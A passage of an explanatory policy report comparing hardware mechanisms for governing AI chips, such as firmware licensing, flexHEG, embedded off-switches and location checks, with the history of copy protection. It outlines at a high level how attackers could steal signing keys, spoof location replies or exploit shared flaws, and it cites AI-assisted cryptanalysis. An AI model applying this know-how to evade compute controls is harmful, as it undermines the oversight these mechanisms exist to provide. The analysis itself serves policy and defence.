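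Version attestation would expose some secret extensions, because a government would have to show that its known chips were running the new firmware. The government could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each signer's key in a device that will not sign two conflicting updates, but they leave the details to future research.

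An expired device could also fall back on a restrictive set of baseline rules instead of stopping. It might still run small computations but not train advanced models. This would make a deadlock much less harmful and assure owners that no later update could take those uses away. That assurance holds only if nobody can change the baseline, so nobody could force owners to accept a fix for a flaw in it, which Petrie and Aarne regard as a major disadvantage. They add that a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, so these would probably have to lock down completely.

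Major governments seem unlikely to accept a complete lockdown as the ordinary result of a failed negotiation. A long lifetime and easy extensions would make the system more acceptable, but would also give attackers longer to exploit a known flaw. Intel's grace periods involve the same compromise, except that an SGX machine still runs when its grace period ends.

### Thousands of off-switches and one public key

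Both designs so far rely on a small number of parts that an attacker might bypass. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading the licence check across the whole AI chip, in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple, essential function, such as sending data left or right at a junction. Without a current licence, the blocks stop performing these functions and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the surrounding circuits, and repeat the work on each chip.

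Each block generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer, called the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence containing that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and deducts from it with each operation. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is a tight budget once the designer adds protection against the usual physical attacks.

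In the main version, the blocks contain no secrets because they only check signatures. Petrie proposes wiring the authoriser's public key into the circuit during manufacture to reduce the risk that someone misconfigures or replaces it, but this also prevents the authoriser from replacing it.

A thief who copies the authoriser's private key can sign a licence for any random number from any chip with the matching public key, and can sell this as a service without giving the key away. The chips cannot distinguish his licences from genuine ones. The authoriser cannot revoke the key in existing chips, because they have no way to receive a new one. If it stopped using the stolen key, it would shut down its honest customers, whose chips accept no other. It can only put a new key in future chips and try to find the thief's customers by inspection.

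If every chip relied on the same signing key, that key would be a global secret like the HDCP master matrix, and stealing it would defeat the rule on every chip already made. It would be much harder to obtain than the matrix because, as with HDCP 2's signing key, taking devices apart would not reveal it. A thief would have to break into the authoriser's systems, bribe someone there, or crack the signature scheme mathematically. Recovery would also be somewhat easier than with HDCP because AI chips with different keys can work side by side, so the authoriser could introduce a new key without waiting for the old chips to go out of use.

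Petrie proposes two ways to limit the damage from a stolen key, and his varied block designs offer a third.

If a million chips were divided into 100 batches, each with its own key, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips. Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the batches would have to be smaller. But the pattern used to print the circuit also fixes the key, so each batch would need a slightly different pattern, which probably limits how many batches are practical. Separate keys also help only if the authoriser stores them separately, because a thief who broke into a single vault containing all 100 could unlock all million chips.

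**Shared signing.** Several organisations could each hold a share of the signing power, so that no licence is valid without a quorum. The size of the quorum involves the same trade-off as for flexHEG updates. If any three of five must sign, a thief has to steal three shares, and the chips can still get licences after two are lost. If all five must sign, theft is harder, but losing a single share would permanently disable every chip. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places to prevent this, though each backup is another copy to steal. Some signature schemes let the organisations replace their shares without changing the public key, which would make one stolen share worthless. That is probably the closest this design could come to renewability, and it would work only if they replaced the shares before the thief had a quorum.

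A chip could contain blocks that use different signature schemes and keys. A thief with one key could then satisfy only the blocks that use it, and the rest would still spoil the chip's results. Petrie proposes this variety mainly to protect against flaws in any one design, but it would also help against key theft if different organisations held the keys.

Some of the alternative blocks put secrets back on the chip. In one version, each block shares a 256-bit key with the authoriser. The keys are all different, so extracting one does not unlock the other blocks, but the authoriser needs a copy of every key. For a million chips with a thousand such blocks each, the list would take up only 32 gigabytes, and someone who copied it could license all those blocks.

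Another version uses no cryptography. The authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 that the block picks at random. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know up to half the bits and could then expect to guess a valid licence in about 2^25 attempts. Petrie would make the block wait a second between attempts, so guessing would take about a year. The block therefore has a built-in lifetime, which nobody can extend by sending it new secrets.

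A design error in the blocks would be permanent too. It could let attackers through or shut down honest owners' chips, and Petrie relies on careful testing before manufacture to prevent both. Owners would also depend on the authoriser to keep issuing licences. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or bring in new ones on a storage device.

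### Checking where a chip is

Location verification only tries to confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is. American officials want this because smugglers move restricted chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh number and times the chip's signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look more distant, but cannot make it look closer. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

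The timing shows only the location of whatever signed the reply. A smuggler who extracted a chip's private key could leave the key on a computer near the landmark and take the chip anywhere. The 2025 attacks on attestation also weakened the case for treating a signed statement as proof of what hardware is running.

Nvidia's location software depends on attestation in this way. It is optional, so it can help a company track its chips but won't catch a smuggler, who has no reason to install it. If the check were compulsory, a chip that stopped replying would at least look suspicious.

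This is the easiest of the four designs to revise. The operator can update the software, move the landmarks, or reject replies signed with a key it knows has leaked. Each chip has its own key, so stealing one does not expose the others. A failed check does not disable the chip, so an honest owner with a bad network connection only has to explain the failure, but a smuggler who ignores the check keeps a working chip.

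### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The first version, published by Rep. Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. Huizenga's 28 June version, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), gives Commerce a year.

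Under the later version, Commerce could require timed replies to a landmark, on-site audits, or regular statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. It could require different methods in different regions. The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a feature that confines chips to an area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, so it does not mandate any of the other three designs.

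Three of its provisions deal with what happens when a check fails or goes out of date:

- **Repair time.** Commerce may require someone to report whenever a check cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries. In doing so, it must allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. This is a grace period, and Commerce would decide its length.
- **Tampering.** The reports may also cover evidence that someone has disabled, deceived or bypassed the check, or has tried to. The wording is "may include", so Commerce could leave out the whole reporting duty.
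- **Later mechanisms.** Within two years, and then annually for three more, Commerce must assess whether better mechanisms are needed, including what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. It would then have up to two years to require any improvements it chose.

The improvements would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already installed abroad would not need them unless it was re-exported or transferred. The first round could arrive as late as four years after the bill became law. Commerce could update the rules for new exports this way, but installed chips would depend on whatever updates their makers and owners chose to provide.

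Rehman (2026) criticises these long deadlines in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman also objects to the bill's "periodic" audits, because random ones would give owners less chance to move chips before an inspector arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about audits is sound, and the June amendment still uses the word "periodic". Commerce could fix this in its regulations.

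The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's optional software makes Foster's account plausible, but software that can measure a chip's location may not do so reliably when the owner is trying to hide it.

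The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for a set of chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

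A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval had been the last one needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, and that congressional leaders might release the text within days. The Chip Security Act was probably one of the three, but on 4 December its inclusion and final wording were still uncertain, and the defence bill had not become law.

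### The four designs compared

| Design | Secret that matters most | Where it sits | What the operator can revoke | What it can repair after sale | What the chip does if renewal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The regulator's and manufacturer's signing keys | With the regulator and the manufacturer | A chip's future licences | Firmware, including the regulator's public key, if the owner installs the update | Halts when its allowance runs out |
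| FlexHEG | The signers' keys, and each device's own key | With the signers, and inside the enclosure | A signer's key or a single device's key | Rules and other firmware, but not the enclosure or a fixed baseline | Locks down, or falls back on the baseline rules |
| Embedded off-switch (main version) | The authoriser's signing key | With the authoriser | A chip's future licences, but not the signing key | Nothing in the security blocks | Stops producing usable results |
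| Location verification | Each chip's attestation key | In the chip | A single chip's key | Software, firmware and landmark servers | Keeps working, but may trigger a report |

Different failures also affect different people. If a chip wrongly fails a location check, the exporter may have to investigate. If a licensing server fails, or flexHEG's signers disagree, companies that have obeyed every rule could lose the use of their data centres. If someone steals an off-switch key, those companies notice nothing, but the theft harms whoever was relying on the rule.

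### Which of them are ready

Ansari surveyed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and graded each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Software-based location checks are near-term. FlexHEG, embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing all need research and development. Export controls and physical inspections are deployable now, and neither requires changing the chip.

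Ansari grades shared control of training runs, in which several parties must sign before a large run can start, as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Ansari grades remote disablement as needing research and development on the technical side, but as speculative on the political side, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off. Shared signing is supposed to reassure those states, but the closely related idea of shared control over training runs is among the least developed on the list.

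Ansari's grade for licensing looks much more pessimistic than Petrie's estimate that firmware could be ready within a year, partly because they expect the system to withstand different attacks. Petrie's firmware version uses features that chips already have and accepts that a skilled attacker with the hardware might defeat it. Ansari gives a lower grade to systems that must resist such attackers, and chose the more cautious assessment wherever published sources disagreed. Ansari worked from those sources and did not test any chips, so the grades indicate how far development has progressed, not whether a mechanism is secure.

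They also do not measure how well a mechanism could recover from a break. Location software scores well on both counts, but it does the least to stop a determined owner. The off-switch would be much harder to bypass but almost impossible to repair, so its designers would have to get far more of the design right before the first chip shipped.

They would also be bound by their choices for a long time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changes to the chip itself would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to reach most of the hardware used for the most advanced AI. If a manufacturer started in 2027, the changes would reach most of that hardware between 2030 and 2035. Petrie's calculations for the off-switch assume that each chip runs for about five years, and the authoriser would have to keep the original signing key secret until the last chip was retired.

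## How far the comparison between copy protection and AI compute holds

Few copy-protection secrets lasted as long as an off-switch's signing key would need to. Hobbyists broke CSS in under three years. Ten months after the first AACS discs went on sale, they published a key that opened every AACS disc. HDCP's master matrix stayed secret for about a decade.

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, wrote that hardware rules for AI chips are conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the industry's name for copy protection. A pessimist could turn that comparison into an argument with four premises:

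1. The person who holds the chip is the adversary.
2. Possession eventually exposes any secret or check inside the chip.
3. One exposure defeats the rule on every chip.
4. Revocation comes too late to undo the damage.

If all four premises are true, rules in AI chips will fail as copy protection did. Rohlf draws a weaker conclusion, because he thinks a mechanism could be worth having if it were extremely costly to defeat. All four premises were true of DVDs, but for AI chips each is true of only some owners and some rules.

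### Owners who cooperate and owners who do not

The makers of disc players had to suspect every customer, because any hobbyist could break the system at home and nobody could inspect millions of homes. The most advanced AI development happens in far fewer places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and that they typically train their systems on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced.

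A building that holds 100,000 such chips is hard to hide. It uses a lot of electricity, which someone already meters, and Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Inspectors can visit the data centres they know about.

Many owners also have reasons to cooperate. A large cloud company has contracts and export licences to lose, and may want to prove where its chips are if that lets it buy more of them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that verification would let American companies sell more chips to "semi-trusted" countries while making sure nobody diverts them to hostile ones.

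CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert adversary has something to lose if inspectors catch it, so a chip that shows lasting signs of tampering may be enough to deter it. Those signs don't deter an open adversary, because it doesn't care if inspectors see them.

People who hold smuggled chips have already broken the rules. *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, although nobody knows exactly how many. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export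 control battleground*, the American agency that enforces export controls has so few resources that stopping smuggling has proved almost impossible.

A chip in a known and permitted place may still be used by someone who shouldn't have access to it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore, which might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A location check gives the same result in both cases.

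The assumption that the holder is the adversary is therefore mostly false when a government regulates well-known companies on its own territory, but it is true for export controls, at least for the chips that matter most to them. This is awkward because inspections and legal penalties already work fairly well on cooperative owners, so the chip has to enforce the rule unaided only when inspectors and courts can't reach its owner.

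### What possession of a chip allows

Attackers have extracted keys from WinDVD, from SGX enclaves and from AMD's Milan processors, so the history supports the claim that people who possess a device or program can extract its secrets. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on a forum run by the blockchain research company Flashbots, instead attributes the weakness of secure processors to too few customers demanding strong ones. Intel removed SGX's original protection against replayed data to make it faster, and manufacturers never built the safer forms of speculative execution (the shortcut that Foreshadow exploited) that researchers had designed.

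This is a good objection. A disc player had to be cheap, and its manufacturer gained nothing from making it secure. An AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars can include much more protection, and a government could create demand for it by making strong security a condition of export. Rohlf acknowledges one encouraging precedent, the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which has largely held up in recent years.

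Rohlf replies that breaking an iPhone is worth much less than getting around an export control, so an adversary would invest far more in attacking AI chips. That adversary may be a state, which can buy many chips to practise on and may also try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. He thinks a state with enough devices can usually carry out physical attacks.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) set the aim that flexHEG, the enclosed guarantee processor, should resist tampering even by states. Nobody has shown that this is possible for an AI chip, and O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against tampering among the open problems. FlexHEG projects have also received little money. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but none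 was active when the post appeared.

An enclosure can be useful even if a state can open it, provided that opening each one takes a lot of work. Ansari points out that a state's best laboratories can edit the circuits inside a chip or probe them for secrets, but that doing this to thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. He worries more about a state that compromises the supply chain. A hidden flaw inserted at the design stage or in the factory would be in every chip of a production run, and the attacker would never have to open an enclosure.

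Ansari concludes that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leaves evidence when a state cheats. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. But evidence of tampering is useful only if an inspector sees it, so this standard works much better under a treaty whose members admit inspectors than for chips in a smuggler's warehouse.

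### One film, many chips

Once someone has decrypted a film, anyone can copy the file and play it on any device. No revocation or repair affects that file. Computing power cannot be copied this way, so an attacker who unlocks one AI chip gains the use of only that chip and has to unlock the next one separately.

Rohlf would therefore judge a mechanism by how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. Suppose it costs *F* dollars to discover a way around the rule and *c* dollars to apply it to each chip. Unlocking *n* chips then costs *F* + *cn*. Two invented examples show how much depends on *c*:

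- **A flaw in shared firmware.** The discovery costs $10 million, and the attacker can then unlock any chip with a program, so *c* is close to zero. Unlocking 100,000 chips costs about $100 each.
- **A separate secret in every chip.** The attacker has to open each chip and extract its key with special equipment, at $20,000 a time. Even if the method itself costs nothing to discover, unlocking 100,000 chips costs $2 billion.

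The firmware flaw is a class break, like the ones that Independent Security Evaluators feared in disc players. A class break does less damage in computing than in films, because an attacker needs physical chips, while a pirate needs only a copy of the file. This difference hardly matters, though, if the attacker already has 100,000 smuggled chips.

A stolen signing key has the same effect as a firmware flaw, because forging a licence for each chip then takes almost no effort. A stolen attestation key could also hide violations on many chips if nobody counts how often it is used.

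Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, by the physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of by a stored attestation key, which can be stolen. Their early version recognised individual chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. It is unclear how well this would work for hundreds of thousands of chips, or against someone trying to imitate a fingerprint. The method also would not prevent the use of forged licences.

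The contrast between films and computing also weakens when the computing produces something that people can copy. An attacker might have to unlock 100,000 chips to train an AI model, but the trained model is a file, which they could then copy as easily as a pirated film. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch a model once its developer has released it openly. Limits on how much computing a country has can still work if control over some chips is lost. A rule meant to stop a dangerous model from spreading has the same weakness as copy protection, except that the first copy costs far more to make.

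An adversary may be able to avoid the mechanism without breaking it. Film pirates mostly ignored HDCP because it was easier to copy the disc. Rohlf argues that adversaries will likewise use AI chips without the mechanism unless every sufficiently powerful chip contains it. Chips without it include those already sold and, increasingly, those that China makes for itself. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites over ordinary internet connections. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) this way, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest systems.

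### The cost of a slow repair in chip-days

AACS LA's revocations often came too late because SlySoft had another key ready. With AI chips, a late repair still stops some of the damage, because the attacker has to keep using the chips to benefit from them.

The damage can be measured in chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip running for one day. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 chips with a flaw that lets him ignore the rule, and he exploits it from the day it becomes public. Suppose also that the chips stay unrepaired for either 37 or 329 days, the shortest and longest waits Genkin and Garman reported for PC makers' updates, and that the repair then works on all of them. Each chip is assumed to do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical maximum.

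| | 37 days | 329 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-days gained | 3.7 million | 32.9 million |
| Operations performed | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Chip-days, adjusted for the growth of computing elsewhere | 3.5 million | 23.1 million |

The last row accounts for the attacker's chips becoming less important as everyone else buys more and better ones. Petrie and Aarne cite the research group Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, a fixed group of chips loses half its share of the total in ten months. The adjusted figures weight each day's work by the share the chips still have.

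A repair after 37 days instead of 329 denies the attacker almost nine-tenths of the unadjusted total. This would be a great success for a rule meant to limit how much computing a rival can use, but it would do little to enforce a rule against training any model with more than a set amount of computing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a former American executive order required developers to report models above 10^26. The attacker's chips would pass the European threshold in three days and the American one in 29, both before the faster repair.

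Delay is also valuable before the attacker finds the flaw. If nobody breaks the rule until 30 months after the chips go on sale, their share of the world's computing power will have fallen to an eighth of its original level by then. Films need a much shorter delay. A defence that holds for three months covers most of a new film's earnings, whereas an AI chip still has about four-fifths of its original share after that time.

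Even this overstates the benefit for rules meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. Delay does much less for those rules than for ones meant to keep a country ahead of a rival. The attacker's share of the world's computing power shrinks, but his chips do as many operations as before. Ansari cites research showing that developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of performance, so the same chips could train a more capable model later.

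The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the attacker's chips receive the repair, since a smuggler would not install it. If his chips depend on flexHEG updates that expire after three months, and the flaw doesn't let him bypass the expiry, he gets at most about 9 million chip-days. If nothing on the chips expires, he can keep using them until they wear out.

### AI that finds the flaws

These waits begin when a flaw becomes public, and AI systems now find flaws much faster than people did when Genkin and Garman collected their figures. One of the clearest examples involves digital signatures, which every proposed chip licence depends on.

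HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers, working with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a computing cost of about $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on things like how the AI should keep track of its ideas.

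The attack recovers the private signing key, and the work it takes depends on the size of the key:

| Version of HAWK | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that it recovered a key for this version in hours on a single server. No computer can yet come close to breaking the larger versions, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to restore its original security, which would remove much of its appeal. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) dates HAWK's withdrawal from NIST's process to 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

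HAWK's designers could withdraw it because nobody had deployed it. If a manufacturer had wired a similar scheme into the licence check of a million chips, it could have withdrawn the scheme only by withdrawing the chips. And if the new attack had been fast enough to use, an attacker could have calculated the regulator's signing key without stealing it.

A cautious designer might choose older cryptography that more people have examined. Anthropic's researchers also used the model to attack AES, the cipher in AACS. It made the best attack on a weakened version, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster, but the full cipher is unaffected. Choosing older cryptography is harder for signatures. Petrie's published off-switch design uses ECDSA, a well-studied signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break. Its possible replacements are newer, so experts have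 had less time to examine them.

Most breaks will probably not involve new mathematics. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test by Anthropic and several universities of how well AI models attack cryptography, reports that five models broke 14 schemes at full strength. Only two of these had a genuine design flaw, and most of the others failed because of mistakes in the program or the specification. An AI chip's firmware could contain similar mistakes. If finding one cost $100,000, an attacker with 100,000 chips would pay one dollar per chip.

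Repairs have not sped up to match. Anthropic says AI models already find so many software bugs that people struggle to check and fix them all. The model took a week to find the attack on weakened AES, but two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it was correct. A chipmaker that receives hundreds of reports has to decide which are real before it writes updates, which its customers then have to install.

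Defenders can use the same tools, and Anthropic expects them to make cryptography stronger in the long run. These tools should help chipmakers most before manufacture, when they can still correct any mistake the AI finds. Once the chips are on sale, the parts fixed in silicon stay the same while attackers' tools improve, so a chip reviewed during design with the best AI available in 2026 may have to withstand attacks that use the AI models of 2031.

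### How much failure a rule can survive

Copy protection let some copying through from the beginning, but it served the studios well enough that they kept paying for it. Kocher and colleagues gave credit cards, with fraud below 0.1 percent, as their example of a successful defence. A similar failure rate for AI chip rules might be excellent or disastrous, depending on the rule.

If a rule covers ten million chips and fails on 0.1 percent of them, 10,000 chips are outside the rule. If one organisation controlled them all and ran them at the speed assumed earlier, it would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in 289. Such a low rate of evasion would be an excellent result for export controls, but a treaty banning training runs of that size would have failed within a year.

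*flex HEGs memo* (2024), which argues for building guarantees into the hardware, sets the stricter standard. It calls for assurance that no credible attempt to break the rules could succeed, because punishing rule-breakers, which is how societies enforce most rules, may be pointless after a catastrophe. Without that assurance, each developer would still worry that a competitor might release a more powerful system first.

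O'Gara and colleagues describe the same problem as a security dilemma. A developer that suspects its competitors of cheating has a reason to cheat too, so that it doesn't fall behind. Doubt about the mechanism could therefore ruin an agreement even if nobody had broken the rules. Film studios never faced this problem, because one household's copying did not force its neighbours to copy too.

Other advocates ask for much less. CSET's researchers concluded that location checks would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price. They also warned of significant shortcomings that they thought had received too little attention, and recommended backing the checks with physical inspections. CNAS proposes introducing on-chip rules in stages. It would start with firmware licences as an extra precaution on exports that are already planned, and rely on them in more hostile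 settings only after the hardware has improved. It would also pay outsiders to look for flaws, beginning with a public prize for breaking the security of today's AI chips.

Rohlf's standard is closer to the memo's, although he is much less hopeful about meeting it. He wrote that a mechanism must be "near perfect" to have long-term value, partly because patching is difficult when the device is in an adversary's hands. That standard seems right for a ban on dangerous training runs but too strict for export controls, where a mechanism that made half of all smuggled chips useless would be well worth having, even if clever smugglers got the other half working.

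Lennart Heim, who studies how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, has called for tempered enthusiasm about hardware mechanisms. In work quoted in Ansari's survey, Heim and his co-authors call computing power a "particularly important" way to govern AI because it is easier to detect and restrict than data or algorithms. But they also warn that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench the power of whoever controls the chips. In another work the survey quotes, Heim and colleagues judged that secure processors could not yet verify the details of a customer's workload unless someone looked directly at the customer's code or data.

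The pessimistic argument is strongest when an uncooperative state holds the chips and even a single violation would be unacceptable, and weakest when known companies hold them and some violations are acceptable. Most current American proposals fall in between, because smugglers are uncooperative but an export control doesn't have to stop every smuggler.

### Shutting down the wrong machine

A more aggressive revocation rule catches more violations, but it also cuts off more honest users by mistake. When AACS LA revoked WinDVD's keys, customers who had missed the update could not watch a film. A mistaken revocation in a data centre could do more harm, because it could shut down a hospital's records system or interrupt a bank's operations.

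If a faulty licence server stopped five million chips for one day, their owners would lose five million chip-days, more than the attacker with 100,000 chips gained in 37 days. A regulator that wants to respond quickly to every suspected break has to account for such accidents.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, objects that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and notes that its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and supercomputers. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the initiative failed.

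Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells the chips these rules would restrict. Its list of uses also makes the danger look wider than it is, because CNAS wants on-chip rules mainly for specialised data-centre chips, which would leave out medical scanners and games consoles. The comparison with the Clipper Chip fits some proposals better than others. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replied that the bill's location checks involve no key for reading anyone's communications, and that companies would hold the location data unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering to report.

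Nvidia's argument about the single point of failure is stronger. A licensing system that can stop every chip is a target for anyone who wants to forge licences or shut the chips down. Requiring more signers to approve each licence makes forgery harder but makes a shutdown easier to cause.

Slowing a chip would do less harm than stopping it completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that restrict a chip's access to its own memory to varying degrees. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance on some AI tasks by up to 80 percent, with little effect on the rest of the chip. An honest owner whose chip was slowed by mistake could keep running other programs while someone investigated. But an attacker whose chips lost 80 percent of their AI performance could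 compensate by using five times as many. The design also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the chip's circuits, and it still depends on a signing key if an outside authority triggers the slowdown.

Governments also have to consider deliberate shutdowns. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a commission of the US Congress that China's leaders may fear relying on foreign technology that another country could cut off in a crisis. They apparently prefer to promote Chinese chips even if this causes near-term shortages. Other countries could reach the same conclusion about a chip that needs a regular licence from abroad. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off anyone's reactor remotely. States that reject a foreign off-switch might buy less powerful chips without one, which the rule would not cover.
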